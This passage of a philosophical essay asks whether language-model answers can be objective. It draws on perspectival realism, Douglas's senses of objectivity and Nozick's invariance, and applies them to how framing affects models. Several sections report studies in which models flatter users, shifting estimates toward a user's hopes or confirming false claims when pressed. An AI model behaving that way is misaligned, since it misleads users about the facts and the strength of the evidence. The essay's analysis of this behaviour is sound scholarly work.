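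## Whether knowledge from a perspective can be objective

The argument that no language model can give an objective answer relies on the premise that an objective answer depends on no perspective. Experiments can measure how much framing changes a model's answers, but they can't show whether this premise is true. If it is true, no scientific result is objective either, because scientists use particular instruments, work with the concepts of their own time and choose questions that interest them. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether knowledge from a perspective can be objective, mostly without language models in mind.

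### The view from nowhere

A room can feel hot to one person and cold to another while its temperature stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* uses examples like this to introduce the "view from nowhere", which Nagel (1986) reached in three steps. We first recognise that things cause our perceptions by acting on our bodies. We then recognise that the same qualities also affect other things and exist when nobody perceives them, so their true nature may not resemble how they appear to us. Finally, we try to describe that nature without relying on any standpoint. For example, warm air acts on our skin, but it also raises the liquid in a thermometer in an empty room, and physicists can define temperature, which explains both effects, without referring to skin.

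Such a description would help people settle disputes between observers and explain, predict and control events. The philosopher Bernard Williams added that it could explain why the world looks different from different standpoints. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there are other ways to achieve these things. People can settle a dispute by deferring to whoever has the highest rank, and a theory can predict well without being exactly right.

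It is also doubtful that anyone could obtain such a description. Testing Newton's laws against the movements of the planets requires assumptions about the planets' masses, how the atmosphere bends light and how telescopes work. If the prediction fails, the observations alone don't show which assumption is wrong, so physicists have to use their judgement. If such judgements always help to shape scientific knowledge, that knowledge is a product of both the facts and the people who study them.

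People who say that there is no view from nowhere may mean that nobody can know the world except from some standpoint, or, more radically, that there are no facts except relative to a standpoint. Adlam (2024), in *Moderate Physical Perspectivalism*, argues against the radical claim. She is criticizing a group of views about quantum physics and relativity, but part of her argument is general. Suppose Alice says that some features of reality lie outside her perspective. If every fact were relative to a perspective, this fact would be too. It can't be relative to Alice's perspective, because it is about what lies outside hers. It could be relative to Bob's only if he had access to facts about Alice's perspective, and the connection between the two perspectives would then be a fact that belongs to neither. Making that connection relative to a third perspective raises the same problem again. So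 anyone who admits that their own view is limited has to accept that there is something beyond it.

Adlam also quotes Nagel, who was less absolute than his famous phrase suggests. Nagel recommended keeping both the personal and the detached standpoint in mind, and accepting "aims that we can achieve only fractionally and imperfectly". Two people who stop arguing about how the room feels and check a thermometer become more objective, though both still have a standpoint. A premise that makes objectivity all or nothing rules out this kind of progress.

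### Eight senses of objectivity

People call a result objective without first showing that it depends on no standpoint. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, Heather Douglas (2013) asks what they look for when they call it that. She leaves out any meaning of objectivity that nobody can check, such as knowledge independent of all human thought. She suggests that to check for such knowledge, we might have to meet non-human knowers and compare what they know with what we know. A language model wouldn't provide this check, because it learned from human writing.

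Douglas finds eight senses, all of them matters of degree. Manipulable and convergent objectivity concern people's dealings with the world. Detached, value-free and value-neutral objectivity concern an individual's reasoning, and procedural, concordant and interactive objectivity concern the way groups reach a result. She was writing about human inquiry, so the last column of this table applies her criteria to a model:

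| Sense | What it requires | What it would take to check it on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulable | People can use the result as a tool to intervene reliably in the world | Act on the answer, for instance by running the code the model wrote, and see whether it works repeatedly |
| Convergent | Several independent routes lead to the same result | Compare the answer with measurements, records or calculations that don't come from the model |
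| Detached | Nobody's wishes take the place of evidence | Change only what the user hopes to hear and see whether the answer changes |
| Value-free | No values enter the reasoning at all | Search the reasoning, instructions and training for value judgements; there will always be some, because developers choose which replies to reward |
| Value-neutral | The result takes a balanced position across a range of defensible values | Ask people with opposing values whether the answer treats their position fairly |
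| Procedural | The outcome is the same whoever carries out the procedure | Fix the model, prompt and settings, and have different people run it |
| Concordant | Competent observers agree without discussing the matter | Put the question separately to human experts and to different models, and count how many agree |
| Interactive | The result survives open argument among diverse participants | Publish the answer with its reasons and let critics with different views challenge it |

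Douglas argues that none of these senses reduces to another. A language model illustrates this. If an operator fixes the model and the prompt and always takes the most likely token, everyone who runs the procedure should get the same answer. The answer has procedural objectivity, even if it is false and the prompt reflects the user's wishes. Douglas sees the same weakness in the rigid rules of human institutions, which remove individual judgement but still contain the values of the people who wrote them.

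Detached objectivity means not letting a wish replace evidence. People often confuse it with value-free objectivity, which excludes values at every stage. Douglas rejects value-freedom as an ideal because values have a proper role in deciding which questions to investigate and which errors would be worse. A model that answers a question about chest pain may reasonably mention a rare but dangerous cause, since missing it would be worse than a false alarm. In Allen and Peterson's hospital experiment, the leading models were not detached, because their estimates moved towards the result the user wanted to show.

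Consistency across framings could be evidence of objectivity in either of two senses. It is a sign of convergent objectivity if each framing is a separate route to the fact, but looks more like concordant objectivity if each framing leads the model to answer as a different speaker. Douglas warns that the strength of convergence is limited by how independent the routes are, and that observers who agree may share an illusion or a bias, particularly if they are very alike.

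Some philosophers want a single definition of objectivity. Robert Nozick equated it with staying the same under certain changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another proposal, by Inkeri Koskinen, that we call a practice objective when it averts errors that arise from human failings, such as illusions and collective biases. She argues that when equipment malfunctions, we disregard the result without asking whether it is objective. It is unclear how her account would classify a model that tells users what they want to hear. The model is equipment, but the fault may have a human source, for instance if people gave higher ratings in training to replies that agreed with them.

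Douglas rejects value-freedom, the sense of objectivity that comes closest to forbidding a standpoint altogether. The other senses she describes all allow people to have a standpoint. But her account doesn't show that objective results are true. She deliberately leaves open whether a reliable procedure reveals what the world is really like, and says that anyone who thinks it does needs a further argument.

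### Two scans of one brain

Perspectival realism holds that the world is independent of our perspectives, but that we always gain our knowledge of it from one. (Caspar Hare uses the same name for an unrelated view about the self.) Ronald Giere gave the view its modern form in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* reconstructs his argument, which begins with instruments.

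Modern science relies on instruments to observe what the unaided senses can't. Every instrument responds to only a limited range of signals, just as the human eye responds to only some wavelengths of light. A CAT scan, for example, combines a series of X-ray photographs into an image of the brain's structure. A PET scan detects gamma rays and shows activity in different parts of the brain. Each scan leaves out most of what the other reveals, and people choose between them according to what they want to know. Giere extends the point to theories, which he regards as sets of models. A model represents only some features of its object, and which ones depends on the scientists' purposes.

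Instruments also add something of their own. Votsis (2012), in *Putting Realism in Perspectivism*, separates an instrument's *focus*, the features it picks out, from its *contribution*, what it adds to the result. Giere says that the output is a function of the input and the instrument's internal constitution, which one can write as

$$o = g(s, c),$$

where $s$ is the signal from the object and $c$ is the constitution of the instrument. The same brain can therefore produce different images without having changed.

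Giere concludes that scientists can say only that a model is similar enough to its object for their purposes, not that it is simply true, because no model fits its object in every respect. If they do speak of truth, he writes, "truth claims are always relative to a perspective". His main example is colour. He says that the sky appears blue to people with normal colour vision, but denies that it is an absolutely objective truth that the sky is blue.

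This doesn't commit Giere to the view that all perspectives are equally good, which he calls silly. Votsis points out that the right drugs will help someone with a bacterial infection more than catching a bus will. In *Knowledge from a Human Point of View*, Crețu and Massimi summarise a chapter in which Natalie Ashton makes a related distinction. A perspectivist denies that anyone can rank perspectives from a neutral position, but this doesn't make all rankings equally correct.

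But the example of the sky may undermine Giere's own conclusion. It is true for everyone, including colour-blind people, that the sky appears blue to people with normal colour vision. Votsis argues that Giere has therefore unintentionally left room for objective truth. An instrument's contribution wouldn't rule out objective truth either, unless it always distorted the signal too badly for anyone to learn anything about the object, and Votsis knows of no argument that it does.

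### Standards of use and standards of assessment

Giere's account also makes criticism difficult. If a claim is true only within the perspective it came from, people with any perspective can approve their own claims. Michela Massimi tries to avoid this problem while keeping the idea that knowledge comes from a perspective. In her definition of perspectival realism, which Adlam quotes, states of affairs don't depend on perspectives, but our scientific claims to know about them do. A perspective therefore affects how people determine whether a claim is true, but not whether it is true.

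Massimi develops this in "Four Kinds of Perspectival Truth" (2018). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks a perspective can serve in two ways. It is a *context of use* when scientists make claims within it, and it then sets the standards those claims must meet. It is a *context of assessment* when scientists use it to judge claims from other perspectives, including those of earlier periods. She adapted the distinction from John MacFarlane, who used it in 2005 to explain how the truth of some statements might depend on the situation of the person judging them as well as the speaker's.

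Precision is one of Massimi's standards. Newton and a present-day particle physicist would both require precise results, although what counts as precise depends on their instruments and questions. The physicist can therefore criticise one of Newton's claims by a standard that Newton accepted. Massimi needs the standards to apply across perspectives in this way, since otherwise each perspective would have its own truths.

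A claim could still pass every assessment so far and be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to treating a claim as closer to the truth when it is acceptable from three perspectives instead of one. Its reason is that someone would have to compare the verdicts from outside all the perspectives, which would bring back the view from nowhere. The objection seems too strong if agreement is only evidence that a result is true, and not what makes it true. A scientist can notice from within her own perspective that people with other methods have reached the same result, and she can become more confident for that reason.

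### Why salt is not a matter of perspective

Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, argues that ordinary realism can accommodate all of this. He calls a fact perspectival if it is true only relative to some perspective, and non-perspectival if it is true whatever perspective anyone takes. He says perspectivism is controversial only if it claims that we know nothing but perspectival facts, either because we cannot know other facts or because there are none.

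He doesn't think the limited range of instruments supports either claim. A witness can tell the truth without telling the whole truth, and her statement stays true when someone adds the rest. Physicists can likewise use detectors that respond to little besides charge and motion to learn that charged bodies exert forces on one another, and this knowledge is true from every perspective even though it is incomplete.

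Models that contradict each other are a harder case. Physicists model water as a continuous medium to explain how it flows, but as a collection of separate particles to explain how a chemical spreads through it, and water can't be both. Chakravartty approaches the problem through the example of salt, which dissolves in water unless the water is already saturated. Salt has a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain conditions. Its tendency to dissolve in some conditions and not in others is a fact from every perspective, so we don't need to conclude that salt is soluble from one perspective and insoluble from another.

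The same reasoning applies to water, which behaves like a continuous medium in some circumstances and like a collection of particles in others. Scientists have to choose an experiment to find out how a disposition shows itself, but what they find is also true for people who chose a different experiment. Chemists can also explain salt's behaviour by the forces within and between molecules, but Chakravartty doesn't require such an explanation. We can know that light produces wave-like effects in certain detectors without knowing why.

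Context still matters in Chakravartty's account, because it determines which question someone is asking. The American bank robber Willie Sutton, asked why he robbed banks, supposedly answered, "Because that's where the money is." This explains why he robbed banks rather than shops. An unhappy childhood might explain why he robbed banks rather than living honestly, and both explanations can be true. Chakravartty suggests that "What is water?" works the same way. The circumstances determine which of water's many dispositions are relevant, and answers suited to different circumstances are compatible.

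Chakravartty also considers the claim that all facts depend on a perspective. One argument for it relies on the idea, which some readers find in the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, that theories help create the world they describe. Chakravartty thinks this idea is barely coherent, because it implies that water really is both continuous and made of separate particles for as long as scientists use both models.

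A perspectivist could accept much of this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Giere's original account doesn't mention perspectival facts, and Massimi already holds that the facts are independent of perspectives. The remaining dispute is largely over whether perspectivism deserves its own name. Chakravartty and Massimi agree that people may need a perspective to discover something that is true from all of them. So the argument against objectivity has a false premise if, by saying that objective answers depend on no perspective, it means that no one needs a standpoint to reach them. The premise is plausible if it means only that the truth of objective answers doesn't vary with the standpoint, but needing a prompt doesn't make an answer's truth vary in that way.

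### One nucleus and many models

Margaret Morrison's example, from 2011, is harder to explain in terms of dispositions. Physicists have more than two dozen models of the atomic nucleus, and most of them are incompatible with each other. The liquid drop model treats the nucleus as a liquid and, as Berkeley Lab explains, describes it using terms such as volume energy and surface energy. The shell model emphasises the orbits of individual protons and neutrons. According to *Models of the Nucleus*, the liquid drop model explains experiments on fission and scattering, while the shell model explains the excitation of single particles and nuclear decay.

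The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Morrison's argument against perspectivism. A perspectivist would say that the nucleus is a classical object from the perspective of the liquid drop model and a quantum object from the perspective of the shell model. But physicists know that the nucleus is a quantum object, so the liquid drop model is wrong about its nature, however well it predicts. The shell model is right about this but doesn't always predict successfully. Predictive success is therefore a poor guide to truth here, and the most anyone can say for each model is that it works for certain experiments. This is instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for prediction and need not describe reality. Morrison calls perspectivism "a re-branded version of instrumentalism".

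Giere's point about selection doesn't answer her argument. A model can represent some of an object's properties and omit others, but it can't select a property that the object doesn't have. A perspectivist could deny that the nucleus has any definite properties apart from our models, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Giere would probably do so. That would block the argument, but it would also give up much of the realism that perspectivists wanted to keep.

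Alexander Rueger proposed a reply with fewer drawbacks in 2005, in work on models of fluids. Models conflict when they seem to give an object incompatible intrinsic properties, which are properties it has on its own. Rueger interprets the models as describing relations instead. The system appears to have one property from one perspective and a different property from another, and both statements can be true. Chakravartty builds on this idea but thinks that the underlying dispositions are usually intrinsic, even though we learn about them through an object's relations to other things.

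Either version, applied to the nucleus, yields true statements about how the nucleus behaves in different experiments. These statements go beyond a record of successful predictions, because they attribute something to the nucleus itself. But Morrison wanted to know about its structure, and these statements describe only its behavior.

The problem assumes that a model gives knowledge only if its parts correspond to parts of its object, and Massimi rejects this assumption. If it were true, the successful models of the nucleus would have to correspond to contradictory features. In her view, models give knowledge of what is possible, impossible or necessary. Physicists could then learn from the liquid drop model how a nucleus might split without concluding that a nucleus is a drop of liquid. This removes the contradiction, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how a model can be about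 a real object if the two don't correspond. It also asks whether the account covers most scientific models or only those that scientists use to rule out possible explanations.

Morrison's own reasoning relies on evidence from outside the competing models. Physicists can say that the liquid drop model is wrong about the nature of the nucleus because quantum theory has support from many other areas of physics. If they had only conflicting models that each predicted some experiments well, they would have much less reason to say which of them was wrong.

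### Prompts compared with instruments

A prompt is in some ways like one of Giere's instruments. A model can't answer without a prompt, just as nobody can take an image of a living brain without a scanner, and the choice of prompt or scanner affects the result. Sometimes the comparison works well. A model asked what the Great Sphinx is may answer "carved limestone" in the role of a geologist and "a royal monument" in the role of an Egyptologist. Both answers are true, because each role turns the same words into a different question. But if a model places the Sphinx west of the Nile under a neutral prompt and east of it under a leading one, the question is the same and only one answer is true.

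An instrument also has a causal connection to its object that a prompt may lack. In a CAT scan, X-rays pass through the head before they reach the detector, so a tumour in a different place would produce a different image. A language model's answer, leaving aside the randomness in choosing tokens, has the form

$$a = h(x, M_T),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $M_T$ is the model that results from training on the text $T$. The Sphinx has affected $T$, because people saw it and wrote about it. It may have had no effect on $x$. Replacing a CAT scan with a PET scan brings in a new signal from the brain, whereas replacing a neutral prompt with a leading one brings in only what the user believes or wants. If the user guessed that the Sphinx is on the east bank, they might have made the same guess wherever it stood.

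Mazviita Chirimuuta distinguishes three ideas in Giere's notion of a perspective. A perspective is partial, it reflects someone's interests, and it results from interaction with the object. A leading prompt can reflect the user's interests without any interaction with what the question is about.

Some prompts do contain evidence, such as a document, a photograph, or a description of what the user can see from where they are standing. A model with access to the web can also retrieve new information. A prompt that contains evidence is more like an instrument, but the user's wishes can still affect the answer separately from the evidence, as they did when Allen and Peterson's models analysed the same price records for users with different aims.

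Even a causal connection doesn't guarantee a good result. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes how an image classifier might label medical scans as cancerous because of non-medical information accidentally encoded in them. He proposes two conditions for keeping a scientific tool under human control. *Tracking* requires the tool to respond to the standards that scientists in the field accept, and *tracing* requires that scientists can use those standards to explain how the tool produced its result. A model whose estimate follows the user's hopes fails the tracking condition, no matter how good its data is.

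A single prompt, such as a sentence with a false assumption in it, is also much less than a scientific perspective. *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* defines a perspective as the set of claims that a scientific community, at its place in history, considers central to explaining what it studies. The trained model may be a better candidate. Ratti discusses the philosopher Paul Humphreys' idea that machine-learning systems bring their own point of view to science, because the computer constructs their internal representations and people often can't interpret them. If that is right, someone who tries many prompts on one model is still working within a single larger perspective.

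Massimi's distinction also reveals a difference between scientific perspectives and some prompts. A scientific perspective sets standards that people working in other perspectives can also apply. A prompt can do the same, for example by telling the model to rely only on published surveys. But if a prompt requires a report to confirm a claim, any false claim could meet that standard, so whatever the prompt claimed would count as true, which is what Massimi wanted to rule out. The user could then ask the same model, in neutral terms, whether the report was correct. The neutral prompt would serve as a context of assessment, although both replies would draw on the same training.

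The reasoning about salt also applies to models, but it gives knowledge of the model and not of the subject it is asked about. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejects false claims less often when a user demands a report confirming them. This is true for everyone, including people who believe the claims, and in Chakravartty's terms it is a fact about the model's dispositions. We learn something about salt by dissolving it because the salt itself takes part in the experiment. The Sphinx takes no part when a model responds to a prompt, so if the model answers "west" under one prompt and "east" under another, that is an objective fact about the model but leaves open where the Sphinx is.

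To draw a conclusion about the Sphinx, one also needs evidence that the model usually answers such questions correctly under that kind of prompt. Technicians gather similar evidence when they test a scanner on an object whose structure they already know. A model's results on such a test may not apply to other kinds of prompt. Someone who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only with neutral questions would have overestimated how often it rejects a false claim when a user demands confirmation.

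## Objectivity as what stays the same across perspectives

Testing a model on known answers doesn't settle questions that nobody has answered yet, so for those it would help to have a sign of objectivity that people could look for in the answers themselves. Robert Nozick proposed one in *Invariances* (2001). He held that an objective fact is invariant under all admissible changes, so it stays the same when, for example, a different observer or laboratory measures it. For a question put to a language model, an admissible change is a change of framing that shouldn't affect the answer.

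### Length and the space-time interval

Nozick's main example comes from special relativity, Einstein's theory of how measurements of space and time depend on motion. A rod that is 10 metres long for someone at rest beside it is 8 metres long for someone who passes along it at 60% of the speed of light. Neither of them has made a mistake. The time between two events also depends on the observer's motion. But all observers who move at constant velocity agree on a combination of time and distance, the space-time interval $\Delta s$:

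$$\Delta s^2 = c^2\Delta t^2 - \Delta x^2 - \Delta y^2 - \Delta z^2.$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, $\Delta t$ is the time between the events, and the other terms are the distances between them in the three directions of space. Suppose a lamp on a spaceship flashes twice, and people on Earth find that the flashes are five years and three light-years apart. In these units $c$ is 1, so the squared interval is $25 - 9 = 16$. For the crew, both flashes happen in the same place, four years apart, so the squared interval is $16 - 0 = 16$.

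On Nozick's account, as Lopez-Paz presents it, the rod's length is subjective and the interval is objective. The physicist Max Born described quantities like length as projections. A stick's shadow changes length as the stick turns, though the stick stays the same.

Nozick thought that invariance explained three familiar marks of an objective fact: people can reach it from different angles, they can agree about it, and it holds whatever anyone believes or hopes. A visitor on foot and an analyst with a satellite photograph can both find out which side of the Nile the Sphinx is on, and it would still be on that side if they both got it wrong.

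### What invariance leaves out

Colin McGinn, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 2002, objected that a length can depend on the observer's motion without being subjective. Anyone can measure it, and it doesn't depend on what people think. He found a similar problem in Nozick's example of a bottle, which keeps its shape and colour when someone moves it. Its position changes, so by this test the position would be subjective. If someone dents the bottle without moving it, its shape changes but its position doesn't, so the shape would be subjective.

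McGinn is right that something can vary and still be objective, but his examples also suggest a way to repair the account. "The rod is 8 metres long" is incomplete until it specifies an observer, and the completed statement is true for everyone. So when answers vary, the question may be incomplete.

Reutlinger (2021), in *Objectivity as Independence*, objects that Nozick makes objectivity too easy to achieve. Reutlinger's own political convictions would stay the same if a grain of sand moved on Mars, but that doesn't make them objective. He therefore restricts the account to scientific evidence, which is objective if it would have been the same had different scientists gathered it or used different methods. A claim of this kind always needs a *contrast class*, a list of the alternatives. By the same reasoning, saying only that a model's answer is stable is not very informative. It is more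 informative to say that the model answers "west" whether the user asks neutrally or suggests "east", and more so if the list also includes questions in Arabic.

Reutlinger adds that there must be no evidence undermining the result. A scientist who hears that another laboratory has replicated her experiment should become less confident if she then learns that the laboratory used a very unreliable method.

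Objectivity also differs from truth. The Sphinx's position doesn't depend on who is asking, so the claim that it stands on the east bank is false for everyone. Nozick's test separates claims that depend on a standpoint from claims that don't, and the second group includes both true and false claims. Lopez-Paz uses "truth" and "objective fact" interchangeably, which makes the difference easy to miss.

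Nozick defined objectivity separately for judgements: a judgement is objective if someone reaches it by a process free of factors that lead away from the truth. McGinn found this much more plausible, but thought the process must also respond to good reasons. He imagined a scientist who rigs a person's brain so that they only wish for things that are true. That person's wishful thinking would be reliable but still irrational. A model's answer is more like a judgement than a fact, so Nozick's definition for judgements suits it better. Changing the prompt's framing is then a way to look for one kind of distorting factor.

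### Lopez-Paz's procedure

If the training text repeatedly stated that the capital of France is Berlin, "Berlin" would be a probable answer. Lopez-Paz argues that people would believe the claim only if they also heard it from friends, teachers, newspapers and encyclopedias. He concludes that a claim's invariance across sources is a better guide to its truth than its probability within one source.

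He had earlier helped to develop a way of training models on this principle, called invariant risk minimization. It uses data from several *environments*, or sets of conditions. In one example, a quantity $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ in turn causes $X_2$:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of size } e, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of size } 1.$$

Each environment sets the value of $e$, the spread of $X_1$. The best estimate of $Y$ from $X_1$ is $X_1$ itself in every environment. The best estimate from $X_2$ is $X_2$ multiplied by $e^2/(e^2 + \tfrac{1}{2})$, a factor that is 0.67 when $e$ is 1 and 0.95 when $e$ is 3. The relation between the cause, $X_1$, and its effect, $Y$, stays the same across environments, so a model that relies on it will also work in new ones.

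Lopez-Paz acknowledges that there was only limited evidence that this method did better than ordinary training. He hopes for more from language models, because they can write out their reasoning, and the reasoning may show where two answers diverge. His proposed procedure has these steps:

1. The model receives a question $q$.
2. It lists perspectives or irrelevant factors that could change the answer, and turns them into prompts $e_1, \ldots, e_n$.
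3. It answers the question under each prompt, which gives the answers $a_1, \ldots, a_n$.
4. It reads all these answers together and extracts what is invariant across them.
5. If they have nothing in common, it abstains.

Developers could then train the model on the question and the extracted answer. This method varies the prompt, whereas self-consistency checks look for agreement among repeated answers to the same prompt.

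Lopez-Paz suggests taking a patient's symptoms as the question and a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist as the perspectives. Suppose that a 50-year-old man has been tired for a year. The knuckles of his index and middle fingers hurt, his blood sugar is high, and so is his ferritin, a protein that stores iron. The model might answer as follows:

| Perspective | Most likely explanation | Also possible |
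|---|---|---|
| Rheumatologist | Osteoarthritis in the knuckles | Joint damage from haemochromatosis |
| Haematologist | Ferritin raised by inflammation | Iron overload from haemochromatosis |
| Endocrinologist | Type 2 diabetes | Diabetes from haemochromatosis, through iron damage to the pancreas |

A vote on the most likely explanations would produce a three-way tie. But haemochromatosis, an inherited condition in which the body absorbs too much iron, appears in every answer, so the model would extract it in the fourth step. Lopez-Paz points out that the invariant answer can have a low probability under every perspective, as it does here. If the haematologist's answer had mentioned only inflammation, the three answers would have had no diagnosis in common, and the model should have output "I don't know".

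The man could still have ordinary osteoarthritis and type 2 diabetes, which are both common at his age. The overlap shows that one condition could explain all his symptoms, but blood and genetic tests are needed to find out whether he has it.

The procedure is a sketch, and Lopez-Paz reports no experiments with it. He names several limits. The result can only be as good as the perspectives the model thinks of, and the model knows the world mostly through text. If it compares too many perspectives, they may share only something uninformative, such as that the man is unwell. Written reasoning helps only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Most importantly, one model's perspectives are not independent sources, so comparing them can expose the effects of framing but not errors that run through all the training text. For those errors, Lopez-Paz recommends other models, retrieved documents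 or experiments. For questions of value, where perspectives may have no common core, he refers to a different method.

Another weakness is that the question $q$ stays the same throughout. If the user writes that everyone knows the Sphinx is on the east bank and asks why the builders chose that side, the geologist, the historian and the tour guide all receive the same false assumption. All three answers could repeat it, which would make it look like an invariant fact. To prevent this, the model would have to vary the question as well as the role. The fourth step also has its own prompt, and rewording it might change what the model extracts.

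### Which changes are admissible

Nozick's definition is of little use without a list of admissible changes, but people can often draw one up if they understand the question, even if they don't know the answer. For example, someone who has never heard of the Sphinx can see that "Is the Sphinx west of the Nile?" and "Does the Sphinx stand on the Nile's west side?" must have the same answer.

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas and asked whether they agreed that the people involved should take a certain action, or that they should not. Anyone who agrees with the first statement has to disagree with the second, whatever the right answer is. The four smallest models, with one to four billion parameters, agreed 24% of the time that the people should act. But they rejected the statement that the people should not act 77% of the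 time, which seems to imply support for the action. The commercial models were mostly steadier, though several still shifted substantially.

Even this pair is not strictly equivalent. Someone who thinks an action is permissible but not required can consistently reject both statements, so the small models' replies could have been coherent. Logic alone could not show whether this explained the replies, so Elkins and Chun had people classify a sample of them. Only one of 198 labels marked an action as merely permissible. They concluded that the instability was real, although counting agreement and disagreement had exaggerated its size.

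Sometimes people don't know that a change to a prompt matters until they investigate. A model asked for the boiling point of water may give 100°C to a cook in London and about 88°C to a cook in La Paz, 3,600 metres above sea level. The question is incomplete, because the boiling point depends on air pressure, which is lower in La Paz. Someone who had never heard of air pressure would probably think the city was irrelevant and one of the answers was wrong. Once the question specifies the pressure, the answer no longer depends on the city.

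Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen as saying that once people have identified the features that matter to a problem, they have also fixed which changes leave it essentially the same. But someone still has to identify those features. The physicist Eugene Wigner gave the example of a falling body, whose motion depends on where and how fast it starts, but not on the lighting or the temperature. He thought that finding the conditions that matter was part of exploring a new field.

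Nozick replies that people work out the facts and the admissible changes together. Scientists begin with whatever seems to stay the same under familiar changes. They build a theory around it, look for new changes to test it with, and revise the theory, the list of changes or the list of objective properties when these no longer fit together. Newtonian physicists believed that lengths and times were the same for all observers. This turned out to be false, so physicists adopted new rules for converting one observer's measurements into another's. Under these rules, the space-time interval is invariant, while length and time are not. Nozick says that nobody could have known the right list of changes in advance.

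Debs and Redhead (2007), in *Objectivity, Invariance, and Convention*, argue that physics can produce objective representations of reality even though it depends on convention. Their argument is relevant to the worry that scientists' conventions decide what counts as invariant.

Lopez-Paz suggests that a model could carry out Nozick's process by itself, using its answers from some perspectives to decide which others to try. A model seems well able to do some of this. For example, it could compare its two answers about boiling water, notice that altitude appears in only one of them, and ask the user where they are. But it would be relying on a fact that people had already discovered and written down. Experiments gave physicists a reason to change their list of admissible changes, and a model limited to what it has learned from text can't discover new facts this way. A model that can search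 for documents, run code or operate laboratory equipment can, and Nozick's account allows it to take part as a scientist would.

A model that chooses its own list could also protect an answer by excluding every change that overturns it. If it answered "west" to a neutral question and "east" to a leading one, it could treat the two questions as having different meanings. A scientist could do the same, but colleagues would probably object. A model's developers can guard against this by fixing the list before they see any answers and revising it only for reasons independent of the answers being tested.

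### When a wording is evidence

A listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) call descriptions *information equivalent* only if a listener can learn nothing relevant to their own choice from which one the speaker uses. For example, a cup that is half full is also half empty, but people are more likely to call it half empty if it was full before, so the phrase is evidence that it was full.

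In an experiment on research budgets, participants gave more money to a team when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Psychologists usually treat this difference as irrational. Sher and McKenzie asked other people to describe the record of either a very impressive team or a very unimpressive one. People describing the impressive team were more likely to mention its successes. A manager who hears about successes therefore has some reason to think that the speaker admires the team, which can explain the apparent bias.

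McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, add that experiments remove this information because researchers assign the wording at random. Participants who respond to the wording may be following a habit that works well in ordinary conversation. To defend a framing effect this way, researchers must show that speakers choose the wording for a reason and that the same reason justifies the listener's response. They have shown this for descriptions of a single feature, such as a survival rate. McKenzie and colleagues don't think anyone has shown it for choices between a safe option and a gamble.

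The same problem affects tests of sycophancy. Seo and colleagues gave every model both a correct and an incorrect opinion on each question, so the opinions in their test carried no information about the answer. Real users may be right more often than not, at least on subjects they know well. A model that gave some weight to users' opinions could therefore do better in ordinary use and still lose accuracy on the test. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) therefore defines factual sycophancy as moving towards a user's belief more than the evidence it provides justifies.

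Bayes' rule shows how far a model should move. Let $H$ be a claim and $w$ the wording of the question. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid w)}{P(\text{not } H \mid w)} = \frac{P(w \mid H)}{P(w \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the wording if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 2, a model with a credence of 50% in the claim (odds of 1 to 1) should move to odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. A model with a credence of 0.1% should move from odds of 1 to 999 to odds of 2 to 999, or about 0.2%. The ratio would have to be 999 to bring that model to 50%.

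Large swings on well-established facts are therefore errors, even though wording can be evidence. When a request for one-sided reasons pointed to the false answer about the angles of a triangle, the models that Adas and colleagues tested gave that answer roughly half the time. If a model starts with a credence of 0.1% in the false answer and always gives the answer to which it assigns the higher probability, it would need a likelihood ratio above 999 to change its answer. A request for one-sided reasons is far less informative than that. The model may instead have complied without changing its credence, but the user still gets a false answer.

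A user's opinion should also carry less weight if it adds no information beyond what the model learned in training. If the user believes something because it appears in a popular encyclopedia, and the model was trained on the same encyclopedia, the model shouldn't count that source twice. An eyewitness's report deserves more weight because the model had no access to what the witness saw.

In practice it is hard to know the right likelihood ratio. *BASIL* (2025) avoids part of this problem by comparing a prompt in which an unnamed person expects a certain outcome with one in which the user expects it. If the two people are equally well informed, any extra shift in the model's answer towards the user's view isn't due to evidence. The comparison may still underestimate sycophancy, because mentioning only one person's opinion can hint that the user shares it.

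A model that gives too much weight to a user's opinion can also mislead that user about the strength of the evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a user who tells a chatbot what they believe and receives examples that the chatbot chose by assuming the belief was true. A user who treats these examples as independent evidence will become more confident without getting closer to the truth. For instance, a user who is 50% confident in a claim might think the chatbot is four times as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one. If it agrees, they would move to 80%. But if the chatbot agrees with every claim, the true ratio is 1 and they should have stayed at 50%.

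Some philosophers think a framing can reasonably change a decision even when it carries no information. Bermúdez (2020), in *Agamemnon and Climate Change*, argues that it can be rational to prefer A to B and B to C while knowing that A and C are the same outcome under different descriptions. In the Greek tragedy, Agamemnon would rather follow the goddess Artemis's will than fail his fleet, but would rather fail his fleet than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. One could reply that he has no settled preference, only two conflicting considerations. McKenzie and colleagues agree that such conflicts can make it reasonable for wording to affect a decision, but say much work remains to show that any particular wording effect arises this way.

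Bermúdez's argument is about what people value and choose. It doesn't give a model a reason to change its answer to a question of fact, such as whether Agamemnon's daughter is dead, because that answer is the same under either description.

### What should change and what should not

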